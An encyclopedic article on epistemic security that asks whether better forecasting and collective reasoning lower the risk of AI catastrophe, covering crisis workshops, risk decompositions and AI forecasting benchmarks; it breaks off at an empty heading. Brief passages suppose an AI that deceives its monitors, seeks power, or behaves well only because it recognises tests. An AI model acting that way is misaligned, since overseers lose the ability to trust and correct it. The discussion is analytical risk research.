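# Epistemic security and AI catastrophe risk: whether better collective reasoning leads to safer decisions

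## What epistemic security means and how it entered AI safety

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes through which people produce, share and judge reliable information and use it in decisions. Researchers who study catastrophic risks brought the term into policy debate around 2020, mostly with pandemics and disinformation in mind, and some have since applied it to artificial intelligence. They argue that better forecasting, truthful AI and resistance to manipulation would help people make fewer serious mistakes when deciding how to build, release and regulate advanced AI, and that this would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. An AI catastrophe is an outcome of AI development that kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control over the future.

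### The crisis workshops

The fullest early statement of the idea is *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge produced with the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It defines epistemic security as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. A society can fail at any of these stages. Scientists may never run a study, the study may never reach the ministry, or the minister may be unable to tell it from misleading research from a lobbyist.

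The group worked through invented crises with professionals from several fields. CSER's *tackling misinformation during crisis* lists six: a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state fake news campaign, an economic collapse, a xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the general population can no longer tell truth from fiction. The participants drew a systems map of each crisis. In the health crisis map, red marks adversaries, blue the groups trying to contain the crisis, green the public and others caught between them, and yellow the points where someone could intervene.

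Four trends came up repeatedly. Modern communication technology makes it easier for adversaries to interfere with public decisions and for blunderers to damage them unintentionally. Information is so abundant that attention is scarce, and publishers sacrifice truth to attract it. Insular communities form quickly online and reject information that contradicts their beliefs. Recommendation algorithms and language-processing systems make it harder for readers to judge whether a source deserves trust. The group warned against addressing these trends one by one, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For instance, a platform that deletes rumours may persuade an insular community that the rumours were true.

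Accurate information is not enough if people don't trust it. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger asks readers to imagine a text message warning of a likely nuclear strike on the nearest city. Even if the warning is genuine, many people who have spent months among bots and doctored clips might take it for a hoax and stay where they are. Covid-19 was a milder case. CSER blames false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus for eroding trust in health authorities and slowing the public response, though that effect is hard to separate from the effects of shortages and honest disagreement about the value of the restrictions.

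### The 2026 report

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) repeated the exercise with 30 experts from industry, academia and government. The resulting report, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), keeps the core of the definition but shifts the emphasis from stopping threats to keeping a country working under stress. It treats information as having a supply chain, which hostile or careless actors can contaminate before, during and after a crisis. Demos (2025) had already called for greater clarity about who in the British government is responsible for protecting it.

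The scenarios are more technological than those of 2020. One is a run on the banks. Another starts with a far-right chemical attack that is then blamed on a minority community using deepfakes. In a third, the legal system breaks down because digital records are corrupted and evidence can't be verified. In the last, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

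The bank run described in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) shows most clearly how the pieces connect. In this account, hostile states spend months weakening confidence in British banks with exaggerated but plausible reports. Investigators then discover some small, real thefts from accounts, which the campaign presents as proof of a cover-up, and official reassurance stops working. Faked videos of trusted financial figures circulate, customers rush to move their money, and the banking apps fail under the load. When one bank asks the Treasury for support, the request seems to confirm the campaign's claims.

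Part of this has happened before. In 2019, rumours on WhatsApp that Metro Bank was in trouble led customers to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours drew on a real fall in the bank's share price. In Seger's other real case, officials were slow to release information after an act of violence in Southport in 2024. Fabricated stories about the attacker's identity spread in its place, and a summer of unrest followed.

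The experts found seven areas where action would help in all four scenarios:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- provenance tools, such as digital signatures that show where content came from
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- the management of AI risks to knowledge production
- crisis protocols for online platforms
- government contingency planning that covers failures of information as well as physical ones

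Scenario exercises of this sort are structured speculation, and their track record is short. Seger credits similar exercises with anticipating the communication failures of Covid-19 and dynamics like those in Southport. The newsletter Distillations/Constellations, in *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), dates the pandemic scenario to 2018, before Covid-19. But public health planners had already been rehearsing pandemics for decades, and one match among several scenarios is weak evidence of foresight. The exercises are better at tracing how a failure in one place spreads to another.

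### What the term leaves to its neighbours

Information security protects data, and the machines that hold it, from theft, tampering and loss. Epistemic security depends on it, which is why cybersecurity is one of the seven areas, but a ministry's assessments can be bad even when its files are secure.

Media freedom is another related concept. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development, treats media freedom and epistemic security as distinct but interdependent. Censorship cuts off reliable reporting, but a country with a free press can still divide into camps that trust none of the same newspapers.

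The guide also separates information integrity, the quality of content, from epistemic security, the stability of the system that produces and checks that content. In the Metro Bank case, a fact-checker could have gone through each message and correctly marked the claim about the share price as true and the claim of insolvency as false, but the depositors needed a source they already trusted that could reach them within hours.

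### The route into AI safety

None of the ten scenarios in the two reports involves an AI system escaping human control. Epistemic security was linked to that risk through separate work by researchers who were asking what makes any large disaster more likely.

Dafoe (2020) made the connection in *AI Governance* a month before the CSER report appeared. The paper discusses existential risk factors, which raise the chance of a catastrophe indirectly. Dafoe compared them to smoking, because a policy that cuts smoking may prevent more cancer deaths than an investment in chemotherapy. Dafoe listed the state of public deliberation as one such factor and suggested that if the advanced democracies became worse at deliberating, they would be less likely to shape AI development competently. Dafoe offered this as a plausible pathway and did not try to measure it.

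*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) gave a more general reason to worry (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Seger proposes that a society needs a threshold level of epistemic security to prepare for and respond to the dangers it faces, and that this threshold rises as the dangers grow. A society could therefore become better informed every year and still fall below the threshold. The argument does not require that public knowledge is in a terrible state or will get much worse.

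*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gave the idea a place in technical AI safety. It draws on the engineering of chemical plants and other hazardous systems, a field that has largely stopped looking for a single root cause of accidents. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, some of them remote, and these feed back on one another. On this view, safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the machines and the people, rules and pressures around them. Researchers who must show that their work directly prevents a failure will overlook most of what matters.

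Hendrycks and Mazeika list "diffuse factors", conditions that make many kinds of failure more or less likely without determining any particular one. They include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, competitive pressure and regulation. Another is "leadership epistemics", by which they mean the awareness, prudence or wisdom of leaders, or the quality of an organisation's collective intelligence. The phrase combines qualities that don't always occur together. A chief executive may understand a danger very well and still be reckless, and better information would do little to change that.

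They also divide AI safety research into four areas. Robustness helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, monitoring detects hazards, and alignment makes the AI systems themselves less dangerous. Systemic safety deals with the surroundings, and its targets include malicious use and poor epistemics. To show how the areas fit together they use a standard decomposition from risk analysis:

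**Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability**

Hazard is how severe and how common a source of danger is, exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. A chemical company can lower the risk of a leak by using a less toxic chemical (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). The multiplication signs only indicate that the terms interact, so the formula can't be used to calculate a probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika match alignment to hazard, monitoring to exposure and robustness to vulnerability. Systemic safety can lower all three.

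The equation has no term for belief, but beliefs can affect its terms by changing decisions. Suppose the head of a laboratory wrongly believes that its new model, which is very good at finding flaws in software, would give criminals little they do not already have. With an accurate assessment, the head could have the dangerous skill trained out of the model, which lowers the hazard; restrict access to vetted security teams, which lowers exposure; or warn hospitals and power companies early enough for them to repair their systems, which lowers vulnerability. The assessment lowers the risk only if the head acts on it, and all three terms stay the same if the head reads it and releases the model anyway.

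A longer version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that this ability may be zero once people lose control of a strong AI system, and the risk then has no upper limit. The laboratory therefore needs an accurate assessment before the release. After most industrial accidents, investigators find out what went wrong and the industry changes its practice, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to do this.

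Their scheme also treats poor epistemics as a hazard that AI creates. They use the term "eroded epistemics" for a loss of rationality caused by floods of misinformation or by highly persuasive, manipulative systems. Bad judgement can therefore be both a cause of dangerous AI and a result of AI.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, start from groups instead of leaders. Pandemics, nuclear war and unaligned AI have little in common technically, but the outcome of each depends on how well groups of people perform. They compare society to a tightrope walker, who could be helped by trying to forecast every gust of wind or by a balancing pole. The pole represents collective intelligence, which is a group's ability to process information scattered among its members.

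Yang and Sandberg draw on two decades of experiments. When researchers gave small groups a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to mathematics, a single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance, much as general intelligence does for individuals. How members interacted, including whether they took roughly equal turns to speak, mattered more than how clever each member was. In another experiment, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a group's conventions. Yang and Sandberg think such minorities can help spot danger early, and they count the AI safety community as one, alongside the scientists who documented the loss of ozone. But a committed minority can also be wrong, and from the outside it looks much the same as the insular communities in the CSER report.

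Yang and Sandberg propose that collective intelligence helps people predict disasters and adapt once they begin. One of their examples is a contest to find ten weather balloons placed around the United States. The winning team found them within nine hours by rewarding people for recruiting searchers as well as for searching. Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that most studies of collective intelligence took place in routine settings, and that researchers don't yet know whether the findings apply to urgent decisions with very high stakes.

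### The catastrophes and the people who decide

Dafoe sorts the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse includes a group using an AI system to make weapons. As Hendrycks and Mazeika note, one malevolent actor may be enough, and a stolen model is easy to copy. Accidents are harms that the developers did not intend but could in principle have foreseen. The most serious would be loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a faulty goal, deceives the people monitoring it or acquires power that they cannot take back.

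Structural risks have no obvious culprit. Dafoe compares them to the effects of the combustion engine, which contributed to climate change and new forms of warfare without any one person's negligence. A race between companies or states is a structural risk, since each competitor has a reason to cut corners on safety while the others do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes another, a slow decline in which people give up trying to establish what is true because checking has become too hard, while AI systems displace human authorities. No single step is a disaster, but together they could leave humanity unable to govern itself.

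A decision-maker here is any person or body whose choice affects how advanced AI is built, released or regulated. Dafoe's list includes AI researchers, activists, public intellectuals, chief executives, generals, diplomats and heads of state, and legislatures belong on it too. Which of them most needs good information depends on the danger. If the main threat is one system that rapidly becomes far more capable than people, Dafoe would concentrate on the few groups likely to build it. The critical moment, a short period in which one decision has large effects that are hard to reverse, might then occur inside a single company. If the threat is structural, there may be no single organization where the critical decision is made, and better beliefs would have to spread through boards, ministries and electorates before they changed anything.

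## The causal chain from better beliefs to lower risk

Better beliefs can only lower the risk of an AI catastrophe through a series of events, and the benefit disappears if any of them fails to happen. Suppose a company is about to give a new model control of the computers on which it does its research. The model has behaved well in tests, but only because it can recognise a test. For better information to prevent a disaster here, five things must happen:

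1. Accurate information exists. Somebody runs an experiment that exposes the model's behaviour.
2. The information survives distortion. No manager softens the finding on its way up, and no flood of confident but wrong commentary buries it.
3. A decision-maker receives the finding, believes it and uses it. This step is uptake.
4. The decision changes. The chief executive postpones the handover.
5. The change averts the harm. The engineers use the delay to fix the model, and no competitor deploys something just as dangerous in the meantime.

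Epistemic tools, meaning systems that help people find out what is true, can help with several of these steps. An AI forecaster can help with the first. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes tools for the second, such as notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and software that highlights persuasive but misleading sentences. Epistemic tools help less with the last two steps, where the outcome depends on what the decision-maker wants and what the engineers know how to do.

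### Unforced errors

The researcher Lukas Finnveden makes the boldest version of the argument in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Finnveden holds that most of the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, comes from "unforced errors", which are catastrophic choices by people who did not want the catastrophe and misjudged its likelihood. Finnveden reasons that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but many underestimate the chance that it will. Expecting people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger would more than halve Finnveden's probability of a takeover. Finnveden extends the claim to human extinction, arguing that the great majority who don't want it could probably stop the few who do.

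A few months earlier, Finnveden had made a milder claim in *Project ideas*, that excellent and trusted analysis of the likelihood of misalignment would significantly reduce the risk of a takeover. Finnveden assumes the third step of the chain by specifying that the analysis is trusted.

The halving in Finnveden's estimate is a personal judgement, with no model or data set behind it. If someone learned today that the world's leaders were going to have accurate views about AI, that world would probably also have competent institutions, clear warning signs and companies that share their test results. Part of the drop could come from those, so a project that improves beliefs but leaves institutions as they are should be expected to reduce risk by less than half.

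Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is also not enough to prevent errors. Suppose one in ten new systems is dangerous. A regulator who assigns a 10% risk to every system is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which ones to stop.

### Three routes to better decisions

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, is more specific about which decisions would improve and more modest about the effect. One section proposes using machine learning to improve political leaders' judgement. These systems would forecast geopolitical events, suggest considerations a leader had missed and point out inconsistencies in the leader's thinking.

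Woodside and Hendrycks argue that better reasoning would lower risk mainly by improving decisions in crises. Leaders in a crisis have little foresight, tempers are high, and they must decide quickly and largely by instinct. Humanity has come closest to a global catastrophe at such moments, they note, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. The connection to AI is partly indirect. Elsewhere in the post they argue that conflict between great powers drives states to look for devastating new weapons, which makes weaponised and power-seeking AI more likely. Calmer decisions in a crisis could therefore lower the risk from AI even if the leaders making them weren't thinking about AI.

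Better regulation is another route. The post mentions it only briefly and doesn't explain the mechanism. Legislatures need years to pass a law, so a rule about a dangerous capability will be ready in time only if somebody foresaw the capability.

The remaining route is to correct the beliefs of companies or states that release systems hastily because they overestimate their rivals' progress. Suppose a company believes that a competitor will launch next month, and cancels a month of safety tests in order to be first. If the competitor is a year behind, the company has taken a risk for nothing, and self-interest alone would have led it to choose differently had it known. But correcting a company's beliefs could also increase the risk, because a company that learns its rival is closer than it thought may hurry.

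Woodside and Hendrycks gave the area two points out of three for importance, but conceded that better epistemics "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own". If nobody has worked out how to align a very capable system, even a perfectly informed leader can only refuse to build it, or wait, and hope that everyone else does the same.

In 2022 they also thought the task was largely beyond the models of the day. But in Forethought's more recent article *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden judge that many useful tools could probably run on existing language models, and that the main obstacle is now how few people have invested in building them.

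### An illustrative calculation

A simple product shows how much depends on each step:

**Reduction in risk = R × m × b × a × w**

R is the baseline risk of catastrophe, m is the share of it that comes from mistakes, and b is the chance that an effort to improve information corrects the mistaken belief. Once the belief is corrected, a is the chance that the decision changes, and w is the chance that the changed decision prevents the catastrophe.

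For R, 10% is a convenient round number. An older problem profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, guessed at roughly that figure for the next 100 years, while noting that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%. The remaining values here are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Let m be 0.6, b 0.05, a 0.3 and w 0.5. Then:

0.10 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00045

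The risk falls by 0.045 percentage points, from 10% to 9.955%. The reduction is small because it comes from multiplying four fractions, even though none of them is especially pessimistic. If the catastrophe killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, this reduction would still save 3.6 million lives in expectation.

The factor b covers the first three steps of the chain. It would equal 0.05 if, for example, the information had a 50% chance of existing, a 40% chance of surviving distortion and a 25% chance of uptake. Guaranteeing that the information exists would then double the benefit, while guaranteeing uptake would quadruple it. The weakest step leaves the most room for improvement, although it may be weak because it is hard to change. Forethought expects uptake to become the weakest step by a wider margin. As AI systems do more of the research and engineering, anyone with enough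 computing power will be able to build good tools quickly, and the harder task will be getting people to trust the right ones.

Finnveden's halving corresponds to a much more favourable set of numbers. If everyone already has well-calibrated beliefs, b is 1, and the reduction exceeds half the baseline only if m × a × w is more than 0.5. Values of 0.8 for all three are just enough.

| Case | m | b | a | w | Reduction from a 10% baseline |
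|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.045 points |
| Same values, but every wrong belief corrected | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 points |
| Roughly Finnveden's halving | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.1 points |

In the middle row, eliminating every wrong belief would only lower the risk from 10% to 9.1%, because most decisions would stay the same and half of the changed ones would fail. To agree with Finnveden, a person must think that mistakes cause most of the risk, that people who understand the danger usually act on it, and that their actions usually work. If m, a or w is 0.5 or lower, the risk can't fall by more than half, however high the other two are.

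A high value for a can be defended, because a chief executive who sincerely believed that a project had a one in five chance of ending human control would have strong reasons to stop. The high value for w is harder to defend, given what Woodside and Hendrycks concede. It would require either that the technical problems can be solved in the time a delay provides, or that the delay can last until they are solved.

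The formula also assumes a single decision-maker. Suppose instead that three companies could each cause the catastrophe, so that all three must hold back. With the illustrative values, each has a 1.5% chance of dropping its wrong belief and changing course (0.05 × 0.3). If those chances are independent, all three will do so in about one case in 300,000. If any one of the three could prevent the disaster alone, perhaps by publishing evidence that forces a government to act, the chance is 4.4%. Companies read many of the same reports, which moves both figures closer to 1.5%. Still, better information reduces risk far more when one well-informed person can stop a disaster than when everyone must agree.

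### When the tools do harm

The same tools might also cause catastrophes. If H is the risk that they add, the net effect is:

**Net reduction = R × m × b × a × w − H**

With the illustrative values, the sign flips once H exceeds 0.045 percentage points, which is not much.

A tool can cause harm by misleading its users, a problem Forethought calls "epistemic misalignment". It arises when developers can't reliably check a tool's answers and so optimize it for the wrong target without noticing. The risk is fairly low for a forecasting tool, because its predictions can eventually be compared with events. A tool that clarifies concepts is much harder to check, since users may reward explanations that merely feel satisfying. In the same article, Forethought also warns of trust lock-in, where early adoption sustains itself, so people keep relying on a tool that doesn't deserve their trust.

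The benefit comes only from the 6% of futures in which a mistake would have led to catastrophe, but misleading advice can also do damage in the 90% that would otherwise have gone well. If a misleading tool turned just one in 2,000 of those into a catastrophe, it would cancel the whole benefit.

Asking AI systems whether AI systems are dangerous is also somewhat circular. Finnveden accepts that people who worry about misalignment should trust AI advice less, but expects a period in which the advice is useful anyway. For instance, developers might have aligned one generation of systems and need advice about the next, more capable one. That is plausible, but it makes the value of the advice depend on developers having already partly solved the problem they are asking about.

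Accurate forecasting tools can also do harm. Woodside and Hendrycks cite a criticism from Nassim Taleb's *Antifragile* that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare, extreme events. An AI catastrophe would be such an event. Woodside and Hendrycks add that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to show whether a forecaster can predict these events, so a minister might have little basis for trusting a forecast of catastrophe, even from a forecaster with a good record on ordinary questions.

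The remaining worry is that research that makes AI better at prediction or analysis may make it better at everything, and so bring dangerous systems closer. In the formula, an increase in the baseline from 10% to about 10.05% would cancel the benefit. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends weighing this drawback case by case. An automated negotiator has little to do with core AI progress, but a tool that automates research in one field may help to automate it in others. Woodside and Hendrycks are stricter and would discourage work on epistemics if it began to advance general capabilities. Finnveden is less concerned, and thinks it quite likely that developers can reach dangerous models by scaling up and adjusting existing ones, with or without better reasoning tools.

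These harms matter more when the chain is weaker. With the values that produce a halving, the tools would have to ruin more than one in 18 of the good futures before they did more harm than good. With the cautious values, a minor side effect would be enough. Someone who doubts that decision-makers will act on better information therefore also has reason to doubt that the tools do more good than harm. H is not fixed either. In an essay on how AI could improve or damage public reasoning, Forethought argues that either trend could reinforce itself, because people with poor tools are also poor at recognising better ones.

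### Why a few months might matter

Companies will presumably build many epistemic tools anyway, since customers will pay for them. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue that building them sooner could still matter. They accept that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. The gain might be weeks or a few months for obviously profitable applications, and could be many months or even years for those the market neglects. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of capability, so even a small speed-up could mean that a protective tool arrives before the danger does.

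A hypothetical example shows why the pace of progress matters. Suppose a protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from 18 months before a dangerous capability to 18 months after it. Bringing the tool forward by three months makes it arrive before the capability instead of after it in about 8% of cases. If faster progress shrinks the 36-month range to 12 months, the same three months make that difference in 25% of cases.

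However, arriving first with a tool is worth no more than the tool itself. An 8% chance of gaining 0.045 percentage points is worth less than 0.004 points, while an 8% chance of Finnveden's halving is worth about 0.4 points. The timing argument therefore helps most with tools that would make a large difference, and it can't make up for a weak causal chain.

There is reason to expect that, by default, AI's ability to create problems will develop sooner than its ability to advise on them. Finnveden points out that AI learns best where feedback is quick and clear, and that inventing a frightening technology probably offers better feedback than working out a good policy for it. A chemist finds out within days whether a reaction works, but a government may need years to find out whether a treaty works.

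Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up beneficial AI applications. Researchers could collect examples of mistaken decisions to train systems that catch such mistakes. They could write tests that developers will compete to pass, or persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for protective work. They could also remove obstacles unrelated to AI, such as a confusing interface or a poor reputation. A small group can do much of this alone, whereas slowing a dangerous technology usually requires wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on accelerating beneficial applications, which include tools for negotiation and safety research as well as tools for improving beliefs.

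Such efforts could easily have no lasting effect. As Forethought acknowledges, the market may catch up, or a new generation of models may make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. A short-lived speed-up is useful mainly if it comes at a critical moment, which few people can predict.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people still think and hold meetings at the same speed. To illustrate, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours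 would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot leave all such problems to advanced AI once they have aligned it, because some will arrive before that AI does and access to good advice takes time to arrange. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. Changing procurement rules, securing confidential systems, training staff and building trust all happen at human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start building and installing AI forecasters, argument checkers and policy advisers now, so that officials are used to them before the pace of change increases.

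This part of the case is stronger than the argument about the order of inventions because it doesn't depend on guessing which capability comes first, and it deals with uptake, where the chain may be weakest. But MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a limit to it. Officials can already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology.

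### Ignorance or incentives

A rival explanation of the risk is that the main problem is incentives. A company may understand a danger and carry on anyway, because its shareholders get the profits while everyone shares the risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise that local incentives can keep groups from outcomes that would benefit all of them, including an agreement to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe. The races that Dafoe counts among the structural risks also fit this explanation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such races could reward the most reckless competitors.

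If this view is right, m is much smaller than Finnveden supposes. With m at 0.2 instead of 0.6, the illustrative benefit drops to 0.015 percentage points, and no amount of good information could halve the risk.

Finnveden's 2024 essay names another significant source of risk: races in which the competitors fear losing about as much as they fear an AI takeover. But Finnveden expects a government that saw a serious chance of takeover to stop the race between its own companies, and is fairly optimistic that rival states would also find a way to stop if all of them put the chance at 20% or more. Much of the disagreement is about whether leaders would stop. Someone who thinks they would keep racing at 20% should attribute a much smaller share of the risk to ignorance.

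The two explanations also overlap, because incentives contribute to the ignorance. Finnveden notes that political and self-serving pressures already distort what people believe. A laboratory head whose fortune depends on the next release, for example, has a strong incentive to find reassuring evidence convincing. The resulting false belief is still a mistake, so it belongs in m, but it lowers b because it will be hard to correct. Finnveden hopes that people often accept the truth when the choice is clear enough, and hold on to convenient beliefs mainly where the evidence is ambiguous. If so, one decisive experiment would help more than many suggestive ones.

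It may also help to agree on a method before anyone knows what results it will produce. Finnveden suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy, modelled on the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. Politicians from opposing parties might agree to respect such an agency while each side still expects the evidence to support its own views. Once the agency has published a conclusion that one side dislikes, that side has a reason to call the agency biased.

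Some kinds of information can change incentives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt observe that agreements every party would accept sometimes fail because no party can be sure the others will comply. AI systems might act as arms inspectors that check compliance without leaking the secrets they see. A leader who already understood the danger, and was racing only out of fear that the other side would cheat, would then have a reason to stop.

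## Forecasting as an input to decisions about AI

Forecasting is the best-measured step between information and action, because a forecast about a definite event eventually turns out right or wrong. People have competed at it for decades, and since 2024 AI systems have competed against them on the same questions. It is less clear what this record shows about AI risk, because most of the important questions there concern events that are rare, distant or dependent on a decision nobody has made yet.

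### Making, combining and scoring a forecast

A forecast begins with a question precise enough that people will later agree on the answer, such as "Will OpenAI file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026?" The forecasting website Metaculus asked a version of this question. "Will AI become dangerous?" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether it had happened.

A forecaster usually asks how often similar events happen, or what will happen if nothing changes, and then adjusts for the details of the case. *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces the instructions for some AI forecasters that Metaculus runs. The model must write down how much time is left, the outcome if nothing changes, a story in which the answer is no and a story in which it is yes, before giving a probability. According to *Programming Prescience* (2026), accurate human forecasters also break questions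 into parts, look for evidence against their own view and revise in small steps as news arrives.

The most common way to score the result is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the difference. The score is the average over all questions:

**Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²**

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Zero is perfect, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. Suppose Anna and Bruno forecast four events:

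| Event | Happened? | Anna | Bruno | Anna's squared error | Bruno's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases its new model by June | Yes | 80% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| A legislature passes an AI bill this year | No | 20% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| A court blocks the company's merger | No | 30% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| A rival releases a stronger model by December | Yes | 60% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
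| Average (Brier score) | | | | 0.083 | 0.204 |

Bruno was closer on three questions out of four and still lost badly, because confident mistakes add heavily to the score, and lower is better. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If Anna believes an event is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

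Checking calibration takes more data. An analyst collects all the events to which Anna gave a probability of about 70% and counts how many happened. The count means little until there are dozens of such events.

Combining forecasts usually helps because some of their errors cancel. If Anna and Bruno average their probabilities, the result scores 0.110, which is better than the average of their two scores (0.143) but worse than Anna's own score. Metaculus takes the median on yes-or-no questions, which keeps one extreme answer from moving the group forecast much.

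### The tournaments of the 2010s

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political predictions in the 1980s. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the specialists did barely better than chance. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which university teams forecast elections, conflicts and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

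In a forecasting tournament, Tetlock's team labelled the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and had them work together. Most stayed well ahead of the others in later years, which luck would not explain. A short course in probability also made ordinary volunteers more accurate, as did working in teams. So forecasting is a skill that people can partly learn, although the agencies that funded the research made little use of this finding. Most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away, and Tetlock doubted that the skill would carry over to much longer periods.

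### How good AI forecasters are

Metaculus has run a series of contests, now called FutureEval, between AI forecasters and professionals with excellent records on the site. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and ten professionals forecast 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' comments. To choose the bot team fairly, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered.

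The two teams then received a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average for each round:

| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
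| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, the bots would score −20 for saying 57% and −0.26 for saying 69.8%. The latest difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). However, a hundred or so questions are too few to rule out a modest human lead, and the four best individual forecasters in the summer round were all human. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots instead of a smaller team, the score fell to −12.08.

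AI has done even better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots. In spring 2026 the best AI system came third. On 20 August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest. De Neufville works with one of the companies competing, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best humans on social and political questions. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the first time any had won. Winning a single contest with hundreds of entrants takes some luck as well as skill, so the team comparison is better evidence of how AI and human forecasters compare.

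A third measure is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute, headed by Tetlock, updates continually with new questions. In October 2025 the best model's Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are themselves far from perfect. Harford explains that their score of 68.9 out of 100 is what someone would get by assigning a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

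Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the announcement. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on today's questions. Some systems may also be copying market prices. On questions taken from prediction markets, an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market price. The institute concedes the first point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection about copying is harder to dismiss, because a system that repeats the market price adds nothing on a question that no market covers. The FutureEval results are less vulnerable to copying, because Metaculus hid the professionals' answers.

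The contests show that AI is now about as good as the best human forecasters at short-range questions about public events, and far cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A regulator can now ask AI hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so cost and delay are no longer good reasons for not having a forecast.

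### People forecasting with AI help

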